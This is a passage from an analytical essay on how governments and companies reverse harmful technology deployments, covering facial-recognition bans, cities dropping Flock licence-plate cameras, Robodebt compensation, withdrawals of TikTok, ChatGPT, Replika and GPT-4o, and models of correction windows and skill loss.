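New Orleans and Virginia both loosened early bans on police use of facial recognition within two years. New Orleans banned it in December 2020. In July 2022, after a sharp rise in murders, its council voted to let police use it to investigate violent crimes. Virginia barred local police from using it from July 2021 unless the legislature specifically authorised it. A year later, a new law authorised a list of uses, as long as the software had scored at least 98 percent for accuracy in federal tests, but still did not allow live tracking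 of people in public. Republicans had just won the governorship, but a Democrat sponsored the bill, so the change of party does not fully explain Virginia's reversal.

Both places replaced a ban with a restriction rather than returning to unregulated use, which may have been an improvement if the ban had been too broad. But police do not always obey restrictions. In 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that New Orleans officers had received live facial recognition alerts from a private camera network for about two years, although the 2022 rules did not provide for this. The police chief had paused the alerts shortly before the report. The newspaper had earlier found that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which both restricted the technology, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

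Rules against predictive policing seem to have met less resistance than rules against facial recognition. Rutgers Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026) describes how Chicago stopped using a list of people whom software had rated as likely to be involved in violence, after evaluations found little evidence that the list reduced crime. Los Angeles dropped PredPol and a similar programme called LASER after critical audits, and Santa Cruz banned such tools. The weaker resistance may be because police can show the public a suspect whom facial recognition identified, but would find it much harder to show that software prevented a burglary by sending a patrol car to the right street.

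We cannot tell from New Orleans and Virginia how often bans fail. San Francisco banned government use of facial recognition in 2019, and Boston and Portland later adopted similar restrictions. Many bans came before police had adopted the technology, including 18 of the 61 cases that Redden and colleagues collected. Some of those forces may have tried it informally, but most had probably not reorganised their work around it. The failures show that a ban can weaken even when police do not depend heavily on the technology, if crime rises and police can say they are making fewer arrests because of the ban.

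### The revolt against licence-plate readers

In 2025 and 2026, many American cities began ending their contracts with Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose cameras photograph passing cars and use AI to read their licence plates. Police can search the records to find out where a car has been, and forces often share their records with one another.

Secure Justice, a campaign group, maintains the *Flock Termination Tracker*, a list of contracts for Flock's surveillance cameras that cities, counties and other institutions have ended, paused or declined to renew. By late August 2026 the group had counted 214 cities and counties since 2021, 90 of them in August alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The dates are approximate because they come from votes, announcements and news reports, not from when the cameras stopped operating.

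Cities gave several reasons:

- Access by immigration officials. The American Civil Liberties Union linked this concern to more than 55 local decisions in the year to July 2026, as Curl reported in *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (2026). Albany, California, shared it. Aleksey (2026), in *Flock is out*, describes how the city let its Flock contract end and also rejected a replacement from Motorola that would have used fewer cameras.
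- Misuse by police. San Diego's council voted unanimously in November 2026 to end its contract. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that several members changed their positions at about the time it emerged that an officer might have tracked a domestic violence victim. Columbus, Ohio, decided in December not to renew after a year of misuse allegations, according to Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026).
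- Privacy and control of data. Plymouth, Minnesota, stopped using its cameras over data privacy, as Kelley reported in *Plymouth is latest Minnesota city to ditch Flock cameras* (2026). Los Angeles police objected to terms that gave Flock ownership of the data.
- Errors. An audit in Los Angeles alleged that in two months police had investigated 161 car owners because Flock had wrongly flagged their cars as stolen.

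*Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) is the source for the Los Angeles details, and it also lists Austin, Cambridge in Massachusetts, and Eugene in Oregon among the cities that had left Flock earlier. Los Angeles may not have left for good, because its police were still negotiating with Flock in September 2026. El Paso ended its contract after the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, barred state agencies from spending public money on the cameras. Florida barred all licence-plate readers from state highways. Both states have Republican governors, while many of the cities that acted earlier lean Democratic, so Flock could not count on either party to protect it.

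These decisions are strong evidence that organised groups can fail to keep a system they depend on. Many police departments wanted to keep the cameras, while each resident who disliked them had only a little at stake. But the police could still investigate crimes without the cameras, as most forces had done a few years earlier. Councils could also change their minds safely because they could blame the company or particular officers for the harm.

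Expiring contracts also made it easier to stop. Fort Wayne's came up for renewal in the summer of 2026, and the council voted 8–0 not to renew it after weeks of study, as Green's *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract* (2026) reports. Bianchi's *New Bedford confirms it won't renew Flock license-plate reader contract* (2026) reports that the Massachusetts city told Flock in October that it would not renew a contract expiring in November. When a contract is up for renewal, politicians have to decide to keep the system, and voters can blame them for that decision if another officer misuses it. They may be able to end it just by declining to sign, which would give Weaver's blame-avoiding politician a reason to let it go.

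Some of these cities have changed suppliers without changing what the police do. Diaz (2026), in *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*, found that some cities were switching to companies that privacy experts considered no better. If the new company's cameras record the same drivers and officers can search the records the same way, the city has kept the deployment. A better contract might still fix a particular problem, such as who owns the data.

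The 214 communities that had left Flock by August 2026 were about 4 percent of the more than 5,000 that the company said in 2025 used its products. That share was rising quickly, and the other 96 percent had not necessarily tried to leave and failed. Most of the reversals were less than a year old and may not last. New Orleans kept its ban on facial recognition for 19 months, and a rise in car theft or a notorious murder could still bring many of the cameras back.

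### Repairing past decisions

Stopping a system does not correct the errors it has already caused. *The Fall of an Algorithm* found that most owners who abandoned a system after deployment did not reopen the decisions it had influenced. As far as the researchers could tell, employers did not review rejected job applications, and Oregon did not re-examine closed child-welfare cases.

England's exams were one exception. Students whose grades the algorithm had lowered got their teachers' grades instead, and exam boards also revised the grades of students abroad who had taken the same qualifications. Idaho restored the original care budgets of people whose support its algorithm had cut. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people who had sued over similar cuts, but hundreds of others received nothing. The study also includes a Dutch payment of €30,000 to each falsely accused family. That payment was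 for a separate scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly demanded that parents repay childcare benefits, and not for SyRI.

Like Michigan with MiDAS, Britain kept the Horizon system while compensating people harmed by its past errors. By mid-2025 the government had paid them more than £1 billion.

Australia's Robodebt scheme has the clearest financial records. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The government agreed to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. It also paid A$112 million to settle a class action. Split equally among all 433,000 people, the settlement would have been less than A$300 each before legal costs.

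A royal commission, the most powerful kind of Australian public inquiry, uncovered more evidence of what officials had known and reported in 2023. The victims' lawyers used this evidence to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. That would bring refunds and compensation to about A$1.34 billion, well over half of which is money the government had taken from the victims.

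| Robodebt repair | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refunds of money collected | A$751 million |
| Compensation, first settlement | A$112 million |
| Compensation agreed in 2025 | A$475 million |
| Debts cancelled before collection | About A$1 billion |

The government stopped the scheme in November 2019, but it began refunds only in mid-2020 and agreed to the largest compensation payment almost six years after the stop. The money came too late for some families, who told the royal commission that relatives had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

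The cost of repairing the harm can delay a reversal. Robodebt took in roughly A$250 million in unlawful payments for each year it ran, which the government would have to refund once it admitted the error. Each year of delay therefore gave officials a stronger reason to keep denying that anything was wrong.

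## Apps and chatbots withdrawn from large numbers of users

Consumer apps have far more users than the cameras and scoring systems that public bodies run, and most of those users chose them. But a large number of users does not by itself protect an app from being removed. India banned an app with about 200 million users in 2020 and met little resistance, while Nepal's government fell in 2025, five days after it blocked platforms with less than a tenth as many users.

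### TikTok in India and the United States

India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps on June 29, 2020, two weeks after a border clash with China killed 20 Indian soldiers. The government cited national security and made the ban permanent in January 2021. TikTok's users had many alternatives. Indian short-video apps gained millions of users within days, Instagram launched its rival, Reels, in India a little over a week later, and YouTube first tested Shorts there. Some creators never rebuilt their audiences, but no large political party campaigned to bring TikTok back.

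India's first ban on TikTok lasted only three weeks. In April 2019 the Madras High Court ordered downloads stopped because it thought the app exposed children to pornography and abuse. It lifted the order later that month, after the company described its content controls. India banned TikTok again in 2020, and anger at China made that ban popular. The second ban lasted even though TikTok had more Indian users than in 2019, so the size of its following cannot explain why the first one failed.

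TikTok said it had 170 million American users when Congress considered a law requiring its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or leave the market. In March 2024 the app urged users to call their representatives. The calls overwhelmed some offices, and a House committee approved the bill 50–0 the same day. Several members treated the calls as proof of the influence they feared. President Biden signed the law in April, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on January 17, 2025.

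TikTok went offline the next evening and came back about half a day later, after Donald Trump promised to postpone enforcement. Meanwhile, hundreds of thousands of Americans had joined RedNote, another Chinese app. Trump kept postponing enforcement until January 2026, when a new joint venture took over the American service and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 percent. The law achieved its main aim of changing TikTok's ownership, but it did not keep users off the app for long.

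TikTok's users had little influence on the vote in Congress but perhaps more on enforcement. Trump had tried to ban the app in 2020. By the end of 2024 he had millions of followers on it and credited it with helping him win young voters. He had also met Jeff Yass, a Republican donor whose firm held a large stake in ByteDance, although Trump said they had not discussed the app. It is hard to know which of these mattered most. The official who has to enforce a law against a popular product may fear its users more than the legislature did.

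### Nepal's two bans

Nepal banned TikTok in November 2023, saying it disturbed social harmony. Users moved to other platforms or got around the block. A new government lifted the ban after nine months, in August 2024, when the company agreed to cooperate with the authorities.

On September 4, 2025, Nepal blocked 26 platforms that had not registered with the government, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and YouTube. The country had about 14 million social media accounts for 30 million people, and many families used the blocked services to talk to relatives working abroad. TikTok had registered and stayed online, and young people used it to spread videos about the wealth of politicians' children. On September 8 police fired on protesters, and 19 people died. The government lifted the block that night. Crowds burned the parliament building the next day, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma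 Oli resigned. More than 70 people died in all.

The block set off the protests, but anger about corruption and unemployment had been building for years. The government had also blocked most of the substitutes at the same time, which it had not done in 2023. The protests are therefore evidence of what can happen when an unpopular government cuts off a whole category of services that people use to reach their families and organise. They give little reason to expect an uprising over the loss of one chatbot.

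### Australia's age limit

Australia's social media law is a partial reversal because it tries to take accounts away from children but not adults. Since December 10, 2025, large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. The law does not punish children or their parents, and children may still view anything a platform shows without a login.

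The limit has reduced the number of accounts much more than it has reduced use. The regulator, eSafety, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reports that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, but 81.5 percent had still used one of the platforms in the previous four weeks. So at least 39 percent of the children had used a platform without reporting an account of their own, perhaps by watching without logging in or borrowing someone else's account. The falls on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok were statistically significant, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026).

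Weak age checks explain part of the result. *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (AdNews, 2026) reports a commercial survey in which only 31 percent of children had ever had their face scanned to estimate their age. Close to half of those said they could pass as older than 16. Some children had moved to YouTube Kids and Discord. There is less sign that children turned to AI instead. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in their use of chatbots.

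These surveys rely on what children say, and the regulator's survey has no comparison group outside Australia. Its baseline period ran into December, when some platforms had already begun removing accounts, so it may understate the fall. A limit like this could also work slowly, by keeping children who are now nine from ever opening an account, and three months is too short to show whether it does.

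The law has survived politically despite its limited effect. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* reports that the government compared it to the minimum drinking age. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ministers wanted tougher enforcement after another study found 85 percent of 12- to 15-year-olds still on social media. Most adults supported the limit, and the users who lost most cannot vote. They could not threaten marginal seats, as Australian clubs had done to defend their gambling machines. Opponents instead went to court, where hearings are due in November 2026.

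| Case | Users affected | Substitutes | What users did | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, India, 2020 | About 200 million | Many | Moved to rivals | Ban lasted |
| TikTok, United States, 2025 | 170 million | Many | Some tried RedNote, then returned | Enforcement postponed, then a sale |
| TikTok, Nepal, 2023 | About 2 million | Most other platforms | Moved or used workarounds | Lifted after nine months, on terms |
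| 26 platforms, Nepal, 2025 | About 14 million accounts | Few | Protested | Lifted after four days; government fell |
| Accounts for under-16s, Australia, 2025 | About half of children aged 10 to 15 | Viewing without an account, exempt apps | Most kept using the platforms | Law kept, enforcement under review |

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy was the first Western democracy where a government order led to a popular chatbot going offline. On March 30, 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It was concerned about a recent data leak, the lack of age checks and the legal basis for training on personal information. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks, though the order did not require it to do so.

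Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* notice of April 12 set the terms for its return:

- OpenAI had to explain, before people signed up, how it used data and what rights they had.
- It had to base training on users' consent or on its own legitimate interest, and could no longer rely on its contract with them.
- People, including those who had never used ChatGPT, had to be able to object to the use of their data and have false statements about themselves corrected or deleted.
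- Users had to state their age, and OpenAI had to plan a stronger system that would exclude children under 13 and older children without parental consent.
- OpenAI had to run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, before OpenAI had met all the later deadlines. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that the company applied its changes, including an online opt-out form, across Europe. The order's only lasting effect was therefore to restrict how the service operated. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024 over the original violations. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, almost entirely on one procedural point, according to PPC Land.

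Deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini called the order disproportionate, and users mostly found ways around it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, and made more use of Tor, a tool for browsing anonymously.

That paper is also the source of a widely repeated claim that the ban halved Italian programmers' output. The figure refers to one measure over two working days. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on GitHub, a code-sharing site, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell from about 2.4 to 1.2 percent. Broader measures of their work showed no clear change.

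A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after. In Italy, experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two days of the ban, and the quality of their work rose. One possible reason is that they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

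A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks it lasted and four weeks afterwards. It found that productivity in Italy fell by 6.4 percent relative to the other two countries, and that programmers there took up fewer new languages. Both studies' results can be true if losing a tool reduces productivity only once a project reaches the stage where the tool would have helped.

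A loss of 6 percent is noticeable but not severe. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and ChatGPT was only four months old, so few firms could have dismissed staff or rebuilt their work around it. In Coate and Morris's terms, most users' switching costs were still low. The Italian case is therefore little guide to how strongly organisations that have relied on AI for years would resist a government.

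### Replika's erotic chat

Replika is an AI companion app, and about half its users treated their companion as a romantic partner. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. In response, Luka chose to remove erotic role play for users everywhere, although the authority's power covered only Italy.

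De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, studied 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day afterwards. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60 a day, because people were posting more overall, but the share of posts that were negative increased. That share did not increase in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention services.

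On March 24 Luka let users switch back to the earlier version, but only if they had joined before February 1. This divided users much as the politicians Pierson describes divide beneficiaries. It satisfied the people with the most reason to complain, while the number of people who could use the earlier version could only shrink. A regulator could wind down a product the same way, by closing it to new users first.

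The Replika case is strong evidence that changing a companion chatbot can upset its users, but weaker evidence of how many it upset or how badly. Reddit posters are not typical customers. A separate survey of 101 people from Replika forums, by De Freitas and colleagues, found that respondents felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not closer than to a close family member. Users who barely noticed the change would have had little reason to join such a forum.

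### OpenAI's withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI made every decision about GPT-4o without government involvement. On August 7, 2025, it replaced the model in ChatGPT with GPT-5, without giving users a choice. After users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would again retire the model, and it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13.

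*"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the first protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. Of the 31 posts that complained about losing a choice in words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52 percent) also made a claim about rights or consent, compared with about 15 percent of posts with little or no such language. However, 31 posts is a very small sample, and people who think in terms of rights may be more likely to write "forced". Still, a government ban is more coercive than a product update, so it could provoke more of this kind of protest.

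The protests continued after their first success. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, an average of almost ten each. ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users when the protests began, or more than 100,000 for each of those accounts. Most chatbot users may have little at stake, like most of Pierson's taxpayers, but a small minority plainly had a great deal at stake.

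Protest posts peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day by then, and it had given about two weeks' notice. OpenAI probably resisted the protest because it had fewer customers to lose. Politicians might consider the number of votes they could lose in the same way.

Substitutes had satisfied many TikTok users, but not these users. Wu found that 37 percent of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model mentioned trust or the relationship, and 28 percent mentioned the lack of an equivalent. These shares are approximate because an AI model sorted the posts and its accuracy was not fully checked. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that the newer models were colder and concluded that something other than empathy had changed. People attached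 to the original may still feel a loss when the replacement performs just as well in tests.

Companies withdraw AI features much more easily before users have had time to get attached to them. Google removed a tool for adding AI images to Google Earth after a day, and Meta dropped an Instagram photo tool after a week (Stan, 2026, *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*).

### Blocks and age limits on other chatbots

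Governments have often blocked chatbots to bargain with the companies behind them. South Korea stopped new downloads of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in February 2025 but let existing users continue. It allowed downloads again in April after the company changed its handling of personal data. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot on X, in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. All three restored access within about a month, after X offered stronger safeguards. If the safeguards worked, these temporary blocks may have achieved more than permanent ones would have.

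More companion apps are setting age limits. In November 2025 Character.AI, which had about 20 million monthly users, stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company made this decision itself, though under pressure from regulators and lawsuits, including one by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had used the app intensively before he died by suicide. California has imposed safety rules on companion chatbots since January 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill for children after technology firms lobbied against it.

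After Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, the company behind Ash, an emotional support app, blocked residents from using it and showed them a message urging them to write to their legislators. Residents could still discuss their depression with a general chatbot, so the ban didn't end the use of AI for this purpose.

| Decision | Who made it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT offline in Italy, 2023 | Regulator restricted data use; OpenAI blocked access | Returned after four weeks, on terms |
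| Replika's erotic chat removed worldwide, 2023 | Luka, after an Italian order | Restored for earlier users |
| DeepSeek downloads stopped in South Korea, 2025 | Government regulator | Resumed after about ten weeks |
| GPT-4o removed, August 2025 | OpenAI | Restored within days |
| Under-18s barred from open-ended chat, 2025 | Character.AI | Company replaced it with other features for teenagers |
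| Grok blocked in three countries, 2026 | Governments | Restored within about a month, on terms |
| GPT-4o retired, February 2026 | OpenAI | Not restored to ChatGPT |

### Whether users oppose restrictions

People who use a product are more likely to oppose banning it. In a Pew Research Center survey in early 2025, 12 percent of American TikTok users supported a ban, compared with 45 percent of other adults. This gap doesn't show that using TikTok changed people's minds, because users were younger on average and people who distrusted a Chinese app had a reason never to install it.

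The difference affects how support for a ban changes as an app spreads. If a third of adults use the app and these percentages apply, 34 percent of all adults support a ban. Suppose use then grows to half of adults. If using the app causes people to oppose a ban, support should fall to about 28 percent. If the new users already opposed a ban, support should stay at 34 percent. A survey that asked the same people before and after they started using the app could distinguish between the two explanations.

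Pew's earlier surveys suggest that politics also played a part. Support for a TikTok ban fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 34 percent in 2025, and it fell among both users and non-users. Trump changed his position in the same period, and some Republicans probably followed him, as Danish voters followed their parties on benefit cuts.

*The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) compares Japanese and English comments on the switch to GPT-5 and connects emotional attachment to people's acceptance of regulation. But comments from people upset enough to write cannot show whether frequent users in general oppose restrictions, or whether using a chatbot made anyone oppose them.

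Even the most attached users may want some kinds of regulation. Of the posts in Wu's data with a specific demand, 46 percent included a demand that OpenAI explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42 percent included a demand for access to GPT-4o. These users might oppose a ban on their chatbot but support a law against withdrawing it without notice, and a survey question about "regulating AI" would not distinguish between the two policies.

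### The harm of an abrupt withdrawal

Taking away a product that people depend on emotionally can hurt them, even when the product was hurting them too. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied posts from five Reddit forums about AI relationships and found that one in ten of a random sample of 500 discussed the loss or end of a companion. The researchers thought Character.AI's limit for minors was much needed, but some users described it as "absolute hell". The closure of Moxie, a robot for children aged 5 to 10, led parents to post videos of their distress (*AI Gossip*, 2025).

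Withdrawing a companion chatbot can distress its users, but that is not always a reason to keep it available. Somebody who stops drinking may also suffer at first. The people most attached to companion chatbots are often lonely or anxious already, so poor mental health after a withdrawal may partly predate it. To learn whether the harm lasts, researchers would need to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who kept the product.

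The choice between a sudden and a gradual exit depends on how much harm the product does in the meantime. Suppose an immediate withdrawal would cause 30 units of distress and a three-month phase-out only 10. If the product does 4 units of harm a month, the phase-out is better because it avoids 20 units of distress and adds only 12 of harm. At 8 units a month, it adds 24, so the government should end the product at once. The government could also withdraw features at different speeds, such as by stopping sexual conversations with children immediately while giving children time to stop using the others.

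A company withdrawing a product gradually would first close it to new users, so that nobody else comes to depend on it. Existing users would need a clear shutdown date and a way to save their conversations. Character.AI tried something like this for teenagers, setting a two-hour daily limit and lowering it over about four weeks. China's draft rules on human-like AI, published in December 2025, would require companies to give notice before taking such services offline.

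Researchers disagree about how much of a companion people should be able to keep. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship to a new one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues emphasize a definite ending. They found that users who thought a change was reversible could get stuck trying to undo it, while people who had chosen to leave showed a greater sense of closure. The team wants companions to have a planned end from the start and to help users build relationships with other people. On this view, OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o in August may have made the model's withdrawal in February harder for some users, because they had learned that protest could bring it back.

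Money would probably not make up for much of this loss. In Wu's study, only about 1 percent of the posts that made demands asked for compensation or another specific remedy. Norway could offer its charities another source of income when it removed their gambling machines, but a government has no obvious equivalent for someone who has lost a chatbot companion.

The company would have to carry out most of the phase-out, because it holds the conversations and can reach the users. But it may not want the phase-out to go smoothly. TikTok and Ash both used their apps to direct users' anger at legislators, and a long notice period would give a company more time to do the same. A regulator that orders a phase-out would therefore need to control what the company tells users about it, or have its own way of reaching them.

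## Whether AI leaves less time and fewer means for correction

Governments phased out leaded petrol long after drivers had come to depend on it. Reversing a harmful AI deployment at that stage could be harder. People may come to depend on AI sooner and forget how to work without it. AI companies can also spend heavily on politics. Once a company has published a model, it cannot get the copies back.

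### How fast people adopt AI, and how slowly evidence arrives

In August 2026, 60.8 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on national surveys. Use at work had reached about 44 percent, in a third of the time personal computers took to reach that level. ChatGPT gained its first billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT then added 200 million more in two months.

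The worldwide figures are lower. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that 18.8 percent of working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) gives 16.3 percent for the start of the year. Microsoft's figure for the United States, 33 percent, is lower than the Harvard tracker's, probably because Microsoft estimates use from device data, while the Harvard tracker uses a survey.

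But people can use AI without depending on it. The tracker found that 40.5 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in August, for 5.3 percent of all working hours. If users work the same hours as everyone else, that is about 13 percent of a user's time, or five hours in a 40-hour week. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a survey in which only 28 percent of employees used AI at least weekly. Frequent users told Gallup that they spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

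Use at work has not risen steadily either. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists the tracker's earlier figures as 40.7 percent in November 2025 and 45.2 percent in May 2026, so August's figure was slightly below November's. Summer holidays may explain part of the drop. Dependence could still have grown over those months. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people tend to use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task the longer they have it.

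Evidence of harm often takes years to emerge. Polish researchers studied whether doctors got worse at colonoscopies after they began working with AI. They finished collecting data in March 2022, and a journal published the results in August 2025. Even counting users can be slow. A Census Bureau survey from June 2025 came out in April 2026, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026). Passing new laws adds to the delay. The European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act, according to Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*.

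The time a government has to correct a harmful deployment depends on how fast people come to rely on it and how long it takes to establish the harm. Suppose a government can tolerate the consequences of withdrawing an AI tool until 30 percent of people depend on it, and investigators need two years from its release to establish that it does harm. If dependence grows by 10 percentage points a year, it reaches 30 percent after three years, which leaves the government one year to act. If it grows by 20 points a year, it gets there after 18 months, six months before investigators have established the harm.

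In general, the window for correction lasts *L*/*g* − *T* years, where *L* is the highest tolerable level of dependence, *g* is the yearly growth in dependence and *T* is the number of years needed to establish harm. If the result is negative, dependence exceeds the tolerable level before harm is established.

| Growth per year | Tolerable dependence | Time to establish harm | Correction window |
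|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 30% | 2 years | 1 year |
| 15 points | 30% | 2 years | None |
| 20 points | 30% | 2 years | Closes 6 months too early |
| 20 points | 30% | 1 year | 6 months |
| 20 points | 50% | 2 years | 6 months |

The last two rows show that a government facing a tool that spreads quickly could pay for faster research, or keep enough alternatives available to withdraw the tool even when half the population relied on it. It could also slow the tool's spread.

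The example assumes that investigators need two years however many people use the tool. In Gans's model, wider use reveals harm sooner. Suppose investigators instead need a fixed amount of experience, such as 20 percent of people depending on the tool for one year or 10 percent for two. If dependence grows by 10 percentage points a year, they still have enough after two years, a year before dependence reaches 30 percent. If it grows by 20 points a year, they have enough after about 17 months, and dependence reaches 30 percent after 18. Doubling the speed of adoption still leaves time for correction, but cuts it from a year to about a month.

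Speed probably matters less than these numbers suggest. Some harms are obvious at once, as with England's exam grades. A hosted AI service records what it tells people, so an investigator with access to the records could find a pattern of harm much faster than the scientists who studied lead did. Regulators can also act under existing law, as Italy's data protection authority did when it issued its order against ChatGPT four months after the product's release.

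A sharp limit at 30 percent is also artificial. Withdrawal would become more difficult beyond it, but not suddenly impossible, and a government could bring dependence back down. American regulators reduced dependence on leaded petrol by requiring new cars to run on unleaded fuel. The harder problem is that nobody knows where the limit is for a real system, so an agency might discover that it had gone too far only when it tried to switch the system off.

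### Whether people lose the skills they would need

A government that withdraws an AI system needs people who can do the work. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that those people could lose their skills suddenly and almost permanently. They built a model in which skill, *H*, runs from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of work that people give to AI. Skill changes over time according to

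d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

The first part is learning. People learn only from the work they still do themselves, 1 − *D*, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The number *ε*, set at 0.01, lets a complete beginner learn a little. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The parameters *α* and *β* set the pace of learning and forgetting, respectively.

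In a second equation, people delegate more work to AI when its capability exceeds their own skill and when others are delegating too. This can create a trap, because people who delegate practice less, lose skill, and then have more reason to delegate.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people and varied the capability of the AI, with 1 being equal to a human expert. At 0.80, people kept more than 80 percent of their skill. At 0.85 they kept 59 percent, and at 0.90 they kept 16 percent. By the paper's measure, which divides an AI's test scores by those of human experts, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in 2023. The researchers accept that such tests may overstate what AI can do in practice.

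The model's rates of forgetting come from four settings.

| Setting | What researchers measured | How the model treats it |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | After four sessions with GPT-4, students scored 17% below others in an exam without it | 17% loss of skill |
| Colonoscopy | After three months with AI, doctors' detection rate without it was 21% lower | 21% loss of skill |
| Navigation | Over three years, heavier GPS use went with worse spatial memory | About 30% loss of skill |
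| Flying | 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness | 38% loss of average skill |

In each setting, Park and colleagues chose the value of *β* that reproduced the single measured decline, so the match is not evidence that the model's structure is right. They also fitted the model to 102 national results from an international school mathematics test, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. Scores fell more where internet access was higher, but many other things changed in those countries over the same 19 years.

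Park and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed the sudden collapse or the near-permanent loss, and they call the threshold a hypothesis. The slow recovery follows largely from their assumption that people with little skill learn very slowly. If the AI vanished and people started again from nothing, regaining half their skill would take about 4.6/*α* under the equation above. If beginners learned as easily as everyone else, so that the learning part were just *α*(1 − *H*), it would take about 0.7/*α*, so the assumption makes recovery almost seven times slower.

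The model also treats a person who has forgotten a skill like a person who never had it. Psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments in the 1880s that people usually relearn something faster than they first learned it. A caseworker who spent ten years judging claims by hand would probably need a refresher course rather than the full training a new recruit would need.

The field evidence that skills decline is better, though still thin. In the Polish study, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. That is a worrying fall in three months. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. They also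 did not test whether the doctors improved again after a period without AI.

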